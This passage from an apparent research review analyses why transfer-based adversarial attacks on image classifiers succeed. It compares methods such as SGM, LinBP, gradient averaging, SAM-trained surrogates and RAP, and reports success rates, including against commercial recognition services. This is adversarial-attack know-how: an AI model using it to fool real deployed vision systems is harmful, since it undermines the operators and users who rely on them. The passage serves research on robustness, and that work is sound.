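The divergence, div, sums the rates at which each component of the gradient's direction changes with its own pixel. It is positive where the directions at neighbouring images spread apart. AAI is therefore a geometric quantity, but it does not measure how steady the gradient's direction is, because if the gradient points the same way everywhere, both the divergence and AAI are zero.

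AAI therefore fails to predict transfer in at least one simple case. If the surrogate and target are the same linear classifier, every successful adversarial example transfers, yet AAI is zero. The AAI and flat-loss explanations of SGM are also different theories, because a high AAI requires the gradient's direction to vary from image to image, whereas the flat-loss explanation requires it to stay the same.

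Zhu, Sun and Li raised AAI by smoothing the surrogate's activation function and reducing the impact of its later layers, and transfer improved in all their tests. Smoothing removes the ReLUs' kinks, so unlike SGM it changes the loss surface. But because their attack combines the two changes, its overall success does not show how much the smoothing contributed.

### What Proposition 1 proves

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with a proposition that SGM can raise AAI. It covers a very small network, a single residual block x + g(x) with two inputs and two outputs, under these assumptions:

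- The loss is the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the score of the correct class, or zero if that score exceeds 1.
- The matrix of first derivatives of g has a norm of at most 1.
- The second derivatives of g with respect to each input are not negative, and are no larger than the mixed second derivative.

The proposition states that some γ between 0 and 1 then gives an AAI at least as high as the ordinary gradient does. It covers only a single step and doesn't mention a target model.

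The proof compares the ordinary gradient with the limit as γ approaches zero, where the branch drops out, the direction of the gradient becomes constant and AAI goes to zero. According to the proof, the ordinary gradient has an AAI of at most zero, so a smaller γ can do at least as well. Even if this is right, it shows only that SGM stops the attack from heading towards typical images, not that SGM makes it head away from them. And the improvement comes from making the gradient's direction steadier, which is closer to the flat-loss explanation than to Wang and colleagues' own.

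For a branch built from ReLUs, the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks. The proposition's assumptions about these derivatives therefore hold trivially within each linear region, but the calculated AAI is zero for every γ, so the proposition shows no advantage for SGM.

The proof also appears to contain an error. It adds the two components of the gradient and differentiates the sum with respect to one input, whereas the divergence differentiates each component with respect to its own input. With the correct expression, the proposition can fail. Suppose all images lie close to the origin, the second output of g is zero, and the first is

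x₂/2 + a(x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2)

for a small positive a. This meets every assumption. For images of the first class, AAI is about 0.54a with the ordinary gradient and lower for every γ below 1. The experiments remain good evidence that SGM improves transfer, but the proposition does not explain why. No AAI measurements for SGM on trained image classifiers were found.

### Short routes without skip connections

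Wang and colleagues tested whether the method needs skip connections by applying it to Inception-V3, which has none. Each block in their example sends its input along four parallel routes, with one, one, two and three convolutional layers, and combines the results. They multiplied the gradient by γ at every convolutional layer, so the routes carried factors of γ, γ, γ² and γ³.

With γ = 0.6, the success rate from Inception-V3 to VGG16 rose from 29.7% to 45.4%. In the same experiment, the rate for ResNet-50 rose slightly less, from 45.0% to 58.7%. Transfer from Inception-V3 also improved both to a target with skip connections (ResNet-152, from 13.8% to 20.8%) and to another without them (Inception-V4, from 29.6% to 44.9%). In a separate test on one block, dropping the gradient through the route with three convolutional layers gave better transfer to VGG19 than dropping it through any other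 route.

Favouring short routes therefore helps whether or not the shortest one is a skip connection. Skip connections provide many short routes, but so do other designs. A plain network such as VGG offers no choice of route because, as Boughammoura (2026) explains in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, the gradient in a strictly layered network has only one route from layer to layer. Multiplying it by γ at every layer rescales the whole gradient without changing any signs.

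Skip connections also don't guarantee a large gain. In the vision transformer ViT-B, reducing the gradient through both the attention branches and the fully connected ones raised the success rate on VGG16 only from 16.3% to 21.0%. In a test on the last layers, skipping the attention branches improved transfer more than skipping the fully connected ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that attention picks up features specific to one model.

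### Straightening the branches instead of shrinking them

A short route passes through fewer layers and also fewer ReLUs, so SGM can't show which of these matters. Guo and colleagues changed only the ReLUs. Their method, linear backpropagation (LinBP), runs the network forwards as usual but computes the gradient as if some of the later ReLUs did not exist. The derivative of a simple residual block is 1 + W₁MW₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and M records which ReLUs are on. LinBP replaces it with

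1 + αW₁W₂

Removing M would enlarge the branch's gradient and so reduce the share passing through the skip connection. The factor α prevents this by restoring the branch's gradient to its original size. LinBP therefore linearises the branch without reducing its weight.

Guo and colleagues first tested the idea on a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, which has no skip connections. With an iterative attack at a budget of 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), they compared several versions by their success on a wide residual network:

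- The ordinary gradient succeeded on 64.3% of the images.
- Actually removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19 gave 76.7%.
- Removing them and then retraining the network for the best number of epochs gave 91.4%.
- LinBP, which left the network itself unchanged, gave 91.6%.

Removing the ReLUs changes the surrogate's loss surface, but LinBP did at least as well without changing it. This is strong evidence that an attacker can get the benefit of a more linear network without a surrogate with a flatter or smoother loss. The experiment also shows that ignoring nonlinearities can help when the gradient still passes through the same number of layers.

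Two papers compared SGM and LinBP on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 surrogate and nearly equal budgets. The newer one, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, also introduced an attack called intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD). The average success rates were:

| Attack | Guo and colleagues, 5 targets | Li and colleagues, 13 targets |
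|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 22.2% | 22.4% |
| SGM | 32.0% | 40.6% |
| LinBP | 46.2% | 41.2% |
| SGM and LinBP combined | 52.0% | – |
| ILPD | – | 57.1% |

LinBP was clearly better than SGM in the older comparison and about equal in the newer one, which included several transformers. SGM did better on the transformers (for example, 10.7% against 7.7% on ViT-B), while LinBP did better on DenseNet-121 (81.6% against 73.3%). Combining the methods helped, so their effects only partly overlap.

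### Measuring alignment during the attack

ILPD divides the surrogate into an early part h and a late part g. The attacker perturbs the image as usual, but shrinks the resulting change in the features by a factor k before passing them to g. The loss to maximise is the loss of

g( h(x) + (h(x + δ) − h(x))/k )

With k = 10, the setting that worked best on ImageNet, the late layers receive features much closer to those of the clean image, so their contribution to the gradient comes from a point where the surrogate is not yet as badly wrong. The attack also has to change the early features a great deal to succeed despite the shrinking.

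Li and colleagues measured gradient alignment during the attack, which the papers on SGM did not do, using ten pairs of VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10. Under an ordinary iterative attack, the surrogate's and target's gradients became less aligned after the first few iterations. ILPD kept them better aligned, especially after the first 20 iterations, and its success rate was 4 points higher by the hundredth.

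They also tested what causes the misalignment by replacing parts of the surrogate's gradient with the target's. They did this for the pattern of active ReLUs in the late layers and for the error signal at the output, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Either replacement greatly improved transfer. The error signal mattered more in the early iterations, and the ReLU pattern slightly more at the end. So the ReLU kinks that an ordinary Hessian misses do affect transfer, but so does the difference between the two networks' predictions, which is unrelated to how smooth the surrogate is.

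These measurements compare two networks without skip connections at the same image, so they show alignment but not how much the direction changes from step to step. No measurement of either was found for SGM, though both would be easy to make on an existing ResNet by varying γ. If SGM already improved alignment with a target at the clean image, its advantage would come from choosing a better direction. If alignment improved only in later steps, as the small gain from one-step attacks suggests, a steadier direction would be the more likely reason.

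## Do surrogates with a smoother loss transfer better?

SGM leaves the surrogate's loss surface unchanged, so results with it don't show whether a smoother surface helps. Researchers have changed the surface while keeping the architecture the same by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image, training networks to have small input gradients, and looking for weights around which the loss is flat. All three methods usually improve transfer. But they also change other things, most often the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, so the improvement may not come from smoothness.

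### Averaging away local roughness

Wu, Zhu and colleagues started from the shattered gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues had described. They reasoned that two accurate networks should have similar losses on a large scale, because both fit the same data, whereas the small bumps in each loss are specific to that network. To remove the bumps, they replaced the surrogate's loss with its average over random noise:

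ℓσ(x) = average of ℓ(x + ξ)

The noise ξ has a standard deviation of σ at each pixel. The gradient of the smoothed loss is the average gradient over noisy copies of the image, which the attacker estimates from m copies. Most of the experiments used m = 20 and a σ of 15 brightness levels, equal to the attack's whole budget.

A simple model shows why averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input could improve transfer. Suppose the surrogate's gradient at each copy has a part of length 1 that the target shares, and a perpendicular part of length 3 whose direction is random and independent for each copy. If the target's gradient contains only the shared part, its cosine similarity with a single surrogate gradient is 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32. Averaging over 20 copies divides the length of the random part by about √20, which raises the similarity to about 0.83.

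Wu, Zhu and colleagues compared the gradients of VGG13 with those of VGG16, and of DenseNet-121 with those of VGG13, at 5,000 ImageNet images. The averaged gradient was better aligned with the target's gradient than the ordinary one, and the alignment kept rising as they averaged more copies. Smoothing therefore improved the attack's initial direction at the clean image. In the lower bound on transfer, by contrast, the surrogate's smoothness only limits how far an attack can move away from the direction of the gradient at the clean image.

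The improvement in transfer was large:

| Surrogate and target | Ordinary iterative attack | With averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG19 | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| VGG19 to DenseNet-121 | 27.1% | 57.5% |
| VGG13 to ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |

Both attacks computed 100 gradients per image, but the ordinary attack took 100 steps with one gradient each, while the other took five steps and averaged 20 gradients at each. The number of steps doesn't seem to explain why the averaged gradients transferred better. In a separate test, an ordinary five-step attack from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG13 on 58.7% of the images, close to the 62.2% for 100 steps and well below the 82.2% for averaged gradients.

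Averaging has limits. Transfer was best at a noise level of about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161, and more noise made it worse. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the success rate from 85.9% to 97.6% when the surrogate was ResNet-20 and the target was a DenseNet. With LeNet, a much less accurate network, as the surrogate and ResNet-20 as the target, the rate rose only from 30.8% to 31.7%. This may be because LeNet's boundaries between classes differ too much from those of accurate networks for averaging to uncover much shared direction.

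This is good evidence that local roughness harms transfer, because the surrogate's weights and predictions stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about surrogates whose loss is smooth because of how they were trained, since training also affects what a network learns.

### A little adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known way to make a network's input gradient steadier. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how much of it makes the best surrogate. They used ResNet-50 networks that had been trained on ImageNet against L2 perturbations of different sizes. Their main attacks were targeted, which means that an example succeeds only if the target model gives the particular wrong label that the attacker has chosen. With a budget of 16/255 and the most effective of their loss functions, the success rates were:

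| L2 budget in the surrogate's training | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. For convolutional targets, transfer peaked at an adversarial training budget of about 0.1 and then fell. This budget is tiny. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an L2 perturbation of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by only 0.07 of a brightness level. For the transformers, the best budget was larger.

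Springer and colleagues attribute the result to shared features rather than smoothness. They changed one image until the surrogate's last layer before the output responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated image. Then they checked whether the target's corresponding layer also responded similarly to the changed image and the second image. With VGG16 as the target, the cosine similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 for one with a training budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again for one with a training budget of 5. They conclude that slightly robust networks use features that many other networks also use, while very robust networks do not use some of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on.

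However, this test can't rule out smoothness as the cause, because the changed images are adversarial examples computed from the surrogate's gradients. If a smoother surrogate produces more transferable perturbations for any reason, it will also score higher on this test. The decline at high training budgets is harder to explain by smoothness, because more adversarial training should make the loss even smoother.

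### Smoothness and alignment measured together

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct test of the second link because they measured both smoothness and gradient alignment in the same surrogates. They measured smoothness by the average top Hessian eigenvalue of the natural loss. The surrogates were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three random seeds for each version.

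Zhang and colleagues first varied the budget of the adversarial training. As the budget grew, the eigenvalue fell steeply and then levelled off, alignment with ordinary targets declined gradually throughout, and transfer rose and then fell. They infer that a small budget brings most of the gain in smoothness while reducing alignment only slightly, and that a larger one reduces alignment further while adding almost no smoothness.

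They tried the same surrogates against commercial image-recognition services. On Alibaba's service, with an attack budget of 8/255, the success rate was 18.6% for the ordinary surrogate, 35.0% for one with an adversarial-training budget of 1, and 15.6% for one with a training budget of 5. At 16/255 the three rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%. The surrogate with a training budget of 5 did worse than the ordinary one at the smaller attack budget but better at the larger one.

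A second-order approximation explains why adversarial training smooths the loss. Near a local minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero, so the loss can rise by at most about ½λε² within a small L2 distance ε, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input. Training against the worst perturbation therefore penalises λ in proportion to ε².

It is less clear why the alignment falls. Zhang and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images, so that the surrogate and the target end up learning from different distributions. To check this, they trained surrogates with four common methods that alter the training data:

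- mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels
- cutmix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels
- cutout, which masks part of an image
- label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct label to the others

All four lowered the alignment on CIFAR-10, though cutout lowered it only slightly and made little difference on ImageNette. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in adversarial training.

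Label smoothing is the most informative of these methods because it made the surrogates smoother on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the alignment between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG16 target from 0.141 to 0.047. At an attack budget of 8/255, even the mildest label smoothing tested reduced the success rate on VGG16 from 71.4% to 44.8%. A smoother natural loss is therefore not enough to improve transfer.

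### Penalising gradients during training

Adversarial training and the four methods above all change the training data. Zhang and colleagues also tried four penalties that leave the data alone. Two act in input space. The first adds the length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss:

training loss = ℓ(x) + c · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The second does the same with the Jacobian, which contains the slopes of all the output scores. The other two act in weight space. One penalises the gradient with respect to the weights. The other is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights θ with a low loss throughout their neighbourhood:

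minimise over θ: the highest loss at any θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

In practice, each training step of SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The table shows the results for VGG16 as the target and an attack budget of 8/255:

| Surrogate training | Alignment, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
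| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 87.1% | 33.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 96.6% | 76.6% |

The input-gradient penalty provides the best evidence that smoothness itself matters. It left the alignment on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, made the natural loss much smoother, and raised the success rate by 22 points. Better alignment at the clean image can't explain the gain. The penalty could still have changed something that neither measure captures, but this comparison comes closest to varying smoothness alone.

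A lower Hessian eigenvalue does not necessarily mean that the gradient's direction is steadier. Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty by approximating the Hessian with products of first derivatives, so their argument concerns the gradient's size. But gradient penalties also greatly reduced the normalised curvature of ImageNet networks, so the direction is probably steadier here, although this has not been proven.

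The smoothest surrogates did not always transfer best. The two input-space penalties lowered the eigenvalue far more than SAM did, particularly on CIFAR-10, yet SAM usually produced more transferable examples on that dataset. On ImageNette the order was reversed, and the Jacobian penalty beat SAM in all 24 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute SAM's success on CIFAR-10 to alignment. Among their single methods, only SAM produced surrogates that aligned better than ordinarily trained ones with surrogates from every other kind of training. They therefore combined SAM with the input-space penalties, and the combinations generally did best on both datasets.

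All these alignments are low. The highest in the table, 0.219, puts the two gradients 77 degrees apart, although two random directions in CIFAR-10's input space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Adversarial examples can evidently transfer almost every time even when the gradients are only weakly aligned. The lower bound on transfer requires alignments above 0.5 in most cases, so it does not cover any of these surrogates.

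### Smoothness matters more for larger attacks

If smoothness keeps an attack direction useful over a longer distance, it should help more at larger perturbation budgets. The results for the input-gradient penalty fit this. With DenseNet-121 as the target on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the attack success rate from 70.7% to 63.7% at a budget of 4/255, but raised it from 93.0% to 96.9% at 8/255.

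Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in correlations across all their surrogates. On CIFAR-10, when the budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation between smoothness and transfer rose from 0.42–0.61, depending on the target, to 0.70–0.77. The correlation between alignment and transfer fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.59–0.82. The surrogate's accuracy had little relation to transfer.

Alignment and smoothness together explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success rates across surrogates. Subtracting the share that alignment explains alone, which is its squared correlation with success rate, leaves the share that smoothness adds. At 4/255, smoothness adds only 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the target and dataset. At 16/255, it adds 10 to 42 points. So alignment is the better single predictor for small attacks, and smoothness contributes substantially for large ones, at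 least on CIFAR-10.

These figures call for some caution because many of the CIFAR-10 success rates at 16/255 are close to 100%, which distorts correlations. The surrogates also come from a limited set of training methods, and each method may change other properties along with smoothness. On ImageNette, alignment remained the stronger predictor at every budget.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ordinary vision transformers with versions trained by SAM. Adversarial examples made with the SAM version of ViT-B/16 had a higher success rate on all six convolutional targets, by 11 to 32 points, even though that version was less accurate on clean images (80.2% against 84.5%). But the SAM version was trained from scratch, while the ordinary version was trained first on a larger dataset and then on heavily altered images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SAM.

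### Flatness in weight space

The success of SAM suggests that flatness in weight space could matter for transfer, even though an attacker changes only the image. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) studied this in *LGV*. They took a trained ResNet-50, trained it for a few more epochs at a constant high learning rate, and saved its weights four times per epoch. Their attack then used a different saved version as the surrogate at each step.

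On ImageNet, this raised the success rate from 45.3% to 95.4% against another ResNet-50 and from 16.6% to 67.8% against VGG19. Some of the gain comes from using several networks instead of one. To separate the two effects, they also averaged all the saved weights into a single network, which had success rates of 84.9% and 42.4%. The loss around the averaged weights was much flatter:

| Surrogate | Largest weight-space eigenvalue | Sum of eigenvalues |
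|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 16,258 |
| Individual saved versions | 168 | 4,295 |
| Averaged weights | 30 | 1,837 |

Flatness in weight space could explain these figures, but it doesn't explain why the individual saved versions transferred less well than the original network, even though they were flatter. Gubri and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions in which the saved versions differ from one another matter as well as flatness. When they took these differences from a second, independently trained network and added them to the averaged weights of the first, the resulting group of surrogates did 8.6 points better on average than one with random differences.

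Gubri and colleagues also combined LGV with SGM. Adding SGM lowered the success rate on all five targets with skip connections, for example from 95.4% to 86.9% on ResNet-50, but raised it on the three without them, VGG19 and two Inception networks. They take the poor results as evidence that skip connections matter less to transfer than the original SGM paper argued. LGV may also already provide much of what SGM adds against similar networks.

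Zhang and colleagues found that LGV's extra training can undo the benefit of a good surrogate. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50 as the target and an attack budget of 4/255, attacks from a single SAM surrogate succeeded 76.8% of the time. Applying LGV to that surrogate with ordinary training lowered the success rate to 70.8%, even though the attack could then use many networks. LGV with SAM training raised it to 81.5%.

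### Early stopping and the seven flatness-seeking methods

Surrogates often transfer best partway through training. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) argue that this is related to how training moves across the loss surface in weight space. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer peaked just after the first cut, between epochs 51 and 55 for every target, and the weight-space eigenvalues fell abruptly at the same time. As training continued, the loss became sharper again and transfer declined. When they moved the cut to a different epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak.

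This shows that the learning rate controls the peak, but it doesn't show that flatness does, since lowering the learning rate could affect flatness and transfer separately.

A shift from robust to fragile features is unlikely to explain why stopping a surrogate's training early helps transfer. The usual explanation, proposed by Benz and colleagues among others, had been that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later, so stopping early keeps the features that transfer best. Gubri and colleagues tested this with altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mainly robust or mainly fragile features. If the explanation were right, a surrogate trained on fragile features should keep improving as training continues. Instead, its transfer rose and then fell, like that of a surrogate trained on robust features. An ordinary surrogate stopped early also transferred best to targets trained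 on either kind of data. These results don't contradict the claim by Springer and colleagues that shared features matter, because the surrogates in that study differed in how they were trained, not in when training stopped.

Gubri and colleagues next trained surrogates with seven methods that seek flat regions in weight space, namely weight averaging, SAM and five variants of SAM. All seven improved on full ordinary training. The best results came from a neighbourhood ρ six to eight times as large as the usual one. With ResNet-50 surrogates and an attack budget of 4/255, the average success rates over ten targets were:

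| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Weight averaging | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 48.8% | 85.5% |
| Best SAM variant, large neighbourhood | 53.1% | 85.7% |

On ImageNet, SAM with a large neighbourhood was 28.8 points better than early stopping. Its gain over full ordinary training ranged from 2 points against ViT-B to 48.5 points against ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet.

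Better accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, because the large neighbourhood lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 75.7% to 74.5%. Regularisation in general doesn't explain it either. When Gubri and colleagues varied the weight decay of ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10, the best value was the one they had used for the targets. Strong regularisation consistently helped in the much simpler models that Demontis and colleagues studied, so this finding limits how far their results apply.

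Slight adversarial training and SAM had nearly the same average on ImageNet, but they did well on different targets. SAM was better against ResNet-50 (85.7% versus 76.3%), while adversarial training was better against Inception-V3 (40.8% versus 20.5%) and ViT-B (17.4% versus 4.0%). If both methods worked only by making the surrogate smoother, the smoother surrogate should do better against most targets. This difference suggests that each method also brings the surrogate's gradient closer to those of particular kinds of network.

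Gubri and colleagues measured sharpness in weight space and did not separate it from input-space smoothness or alignment. Zhang and colleagues measured both for SAM and found a modest, unstable improvement in smoothness and a clear improvement in alignment. They suggest that SAM yields a single network that behaves like an average of many, which would explain its alignment with other networks, but they call this speculative.

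This is one way flatness in weight space could help transfer without making the loss flatter around an image. Residual connections may not have the same effect, because they flatten the weight-space loss by changing the architecture, whereas SAM selects different weights within the same architecture. Most of the surrogates in these experiments were ResNets, so nearly all of the gains are in addition to any effect of their residual connections.

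### When more smoothing stops helping

If adversarial training helps because it removes noise from the gradient, an attack that averages away such noise should have little left to do on an adversarially trained surrogate. Jiang and Chen tested input diversity, in the form that randomly shrinks and pads the image before each gradient step. They used two ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet and four targets from other families:

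| Surrogate | Without random resizing | With random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Resizing helped the ordinary surrogate and hurt the adversarially trained one. Jiang and Chen propose that resizing shifts the gradient by a similar amount in both networks, but reduces its variance only where the gradient is noisy. Their measurements fit this explanation, as does the idea that the adversarially trained surrogate is better partly because its gradient is steady. They present the explanation as a candidate, partly because it rests on a simplified linear model that doesn't describe the real gradients well.

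The adversarially trained surrogate stayed ahead even when only the ordinary one used random resizing (76.0% against 58.6%). Its advantage may therefore come partly from what it has learned and not only from having less noise. But random resizing removes noise imperfectly, so the remaining gap doesn't measure how much of the advantage comes from what it has learned.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made transfer much worse. Without resizing, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-18 succeeded 83.9% of the time on two ordinary targets, compared with 29.1% and 24.9% for attacks from two adversarially trained surrogates. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that too much adversarial training hurts transfer. Jiang and Chen also saw transfer rise and then fall when they varied the training budget. Awad and colleagues reported an improvement in 2025 for four adversarially trained architectures, but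 their figure is an average, so it doesn't show that more adversarial training always helps.

Jiang and Chen also used their local gradient consistency, measured at clean images, to predict whether resizing would help. Their rule, fixed in advance, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for seven new ImageNet surrogates. However, the measure only separated adversarially trained surrogates from ordinary ones. Within each group, higher consistency did not reliably mean a larger effect. On CIFAR-100, where resizing made little difference, the rule was right for only three of seven surrogates.

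The measure also showed no advantage over knowing how the surrogate had been trained, since an attacker who knows that a network has had adversarial training can predict the effect of resizing without measuring its gradient. The experiment therefore can't show whether that effect comes from the steadiness of the gradient or from some other result of adversarial training.

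## Does it help if the adversarial example itself lies in a flat region?

Training a smoother surrogate changes the loss surface. Other research keeps the surface as it is and studies where on it an attack should end. The central claim of this research, and the best-known one about flatness and transfer, is that an adversarial example transfers better if the surrogate's loss is high at all the points around it as well as at the example itself. Attacks based on this idea have some of the highest success rates in the literature, but most of them also average many gradients, which improves transfer for a different reason.

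### The analogy with training

The idea comes from research on how networks generalise. Training minimises the loss on the training data, in the hope that the loss will also be low on new data. Many researchers think that flat minima generalise better because new data shift the loss surface a little, and a small shift matters less where the surface is flat. Transfer is a similar problem, with the perturbation in place of the weights, the surrogate in place of the training data and the target in place of the new data. The attacker looks for an image with a high loss on the surrogate and hopes that the loss will also be high on the target.

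For example, suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks within the attacker's budget, one 10 high that falls by 10 per unit of distance from its top, and one 8 high that falls by only 1 per unit. An ordinary attack tends to end at the first peak because it is higher. But if the target's loss is the same curve shifted sideways by half a unit, the example from the first peak has a loss of 5 on the target, and the one from the second has a loss of 7.5.

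The argument works if the target's loss is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, because the target's loss at the example is then at least as high as the surrogate's lowest loss within the distance of the shift. But real networks differ in other ways too. If the target relies on features that the surrogate ignores, a flat region in the surrogate's loss does not guarantee that the example will transfer.

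Flatness alone isn't enough either, because a confident network's loss is almost flat at the clean image, which isn't adversarial. The claim that flatness helps therefore only makes sense when comparing examples with similarly high loss on the surrogate.

### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, turned the idea into an attack, RAP. Written for the loss ℓ of the correct label, its objective is

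maximise over x′: the lowest value of ℓ(x′ + n) for any n with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

where x′ has to stay within the usual budget around the clean image. The perturbation n is "reverse" because it tries to undo the attack. At each step, the attacker first computes n with up to eight small steps that lower the surrogate's loss. Then the attacker takes the gradient at x′ + n and uses it to update x′.

The attacks ran for 400 steps on 1,000 ImageNet-type images, with a budget of 16/255. RAP raised the success rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 from 34.6% to 57.0% without momentum, and from 50.3% to 75.9% with it. Qin and colleagues report average gains of 9.6 and 16.3 points over all pairs of networks. On Google's image-recognition service, adding RAP to a strong targeted attack raised its successes from 232 to 342 out of 500.

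Moving the finished examples in random directions changed the surrogate's loss less for RAP than for the ordinary attacks. This shows that RAP finds flatter regions in that sense, but not that it achieves its stated objective. In most of the experiments, εₙ was 16/255, the same as the attack's budget. The clean image therefore always lies within the region that n can reach, so the lowest loss in that region cannot exceed the loss at the clean image, and no example can have a high loss throughout the region.

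RAP may therefore help for another reason, which is that the reverse perturbation moves the image to a point where the surrogate is less badly wrong, and perhaps right again, before the attacker takes the gradient. ILPD, the attack by Li and colleagues that shrinks changes in the surrogate's features, does something similar and keeps the surrogate's and target's gradients better aligned. It would be easy to measure whether RAP also improves this alignment.

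One result does favour an explanation based on where the attack ends. Qin and colleagues tried a version that adds the reverse perturbation only after the first 100 steps. It did slightly better than the full version in most cases, with an average gain of 2.6 points in targeted attacks, so the benefit doesn't depend on a better direction at the start.

### Penalising the gradient near the example

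Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, measure flatness by the size of the gradient. Their objective is

maximise over x′: ℓ(x′) − λ · (largest ‖∇ℓ(z)‖ for any z within ζ of x′)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the largest gradient is impractical, so they take a random point z near x′ and use both the loss and the gradient there. The derivative of the penalty contains the Hessian, which they approximate by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. The direction of the attack at each step becomes

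(1 − b) · ∇ℓ(z) + b · ∇ℓ(z − αv)

where v is the direction of the gradient at z, α is a small step size and b = λ/α. The attack, called PGN, averages this over 20 random points and adds momentum. The best value of b was 0.5, which gives both gradients equal weight. In practice, then, the attacker averages 40 gradients, half of them from points slightly downhill.

On its own, averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image already improves transfer considerably, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues had found. An experiment that Ge and colleagues ran for another purpose gives an idea of how much it contributes here. They reduced α to almost nothing while keeping b at 0.5. This makes λ tiny and the two gradients nearly identical, so the penalty disappears but the averaging over 20 points remains. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

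| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| PGN with almost no penalty | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| PGN with the usual penalty | 91.6% | 90.6% |

Without the penalty, the attack kept about 85% of its improvement over the momentum attack. Ge and colleagues say this version falls back to the momentum attack, but its success rates are more than 30 percentage points higher than the momentum attack's.

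The penalty itself seems to have a smaller effect. Adding it to six existing attacks, without sampling random points, raised the average success rate on six unseen targets by between 2.5 and 6 points. This still isn't a pure test of flatness, because the attacker combines two gradients instead of using one.

PGN can also be combined with SGM, the attack that favours the gradient through skip connections. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the average success rate across seven targets was 47.0% for the momentum attack, 54.8% with SGM, 67.3% with PGN and 68.6% with both. SGM added 7.8 points to the momentum attack but only 1.3 to PGN. The two methods may correct much the same weakness in the surrogate's gradient, although they do so in different ways.

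### Do flatter examples transfer better?

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, measured flatness and transfer for nine attacks, including RAP, PGN and their own attack, NCS. They used two surrogates, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and 100 images, and tested transfer among five networks. Around each finished example, they sampled 100 random points and computed two measures:

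- the loss slope, which is the average change in loss from the example to a sampled point, divided by the distance
- the standard deviation of the loss over the sampled points

Both measures correlated strongly with transfer. The rank correlation between loss slope and success rate was −0.90 for ResNet-50 and −0.87 for Inception-v3, so attacks that ended in flatter regions usually transferred better. For the standard deviation, Qiu and colleagues report correlations of −0.92 and −1, but the values they list for each attack give −0.88 and −0.95.

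These correlations compare nine attacks, not individual adversarial examples. Several of the attacks that transferred best also average gradients over many points, which could produce both the flatness and the transfer. Some of the results for ResNet-50 illustrate the problem:

| Attack | Loss slope | Standard deviation | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.440 | 0.408 | 58.3% |
| VNI | 0.318 | 0.397 | 83.9% |
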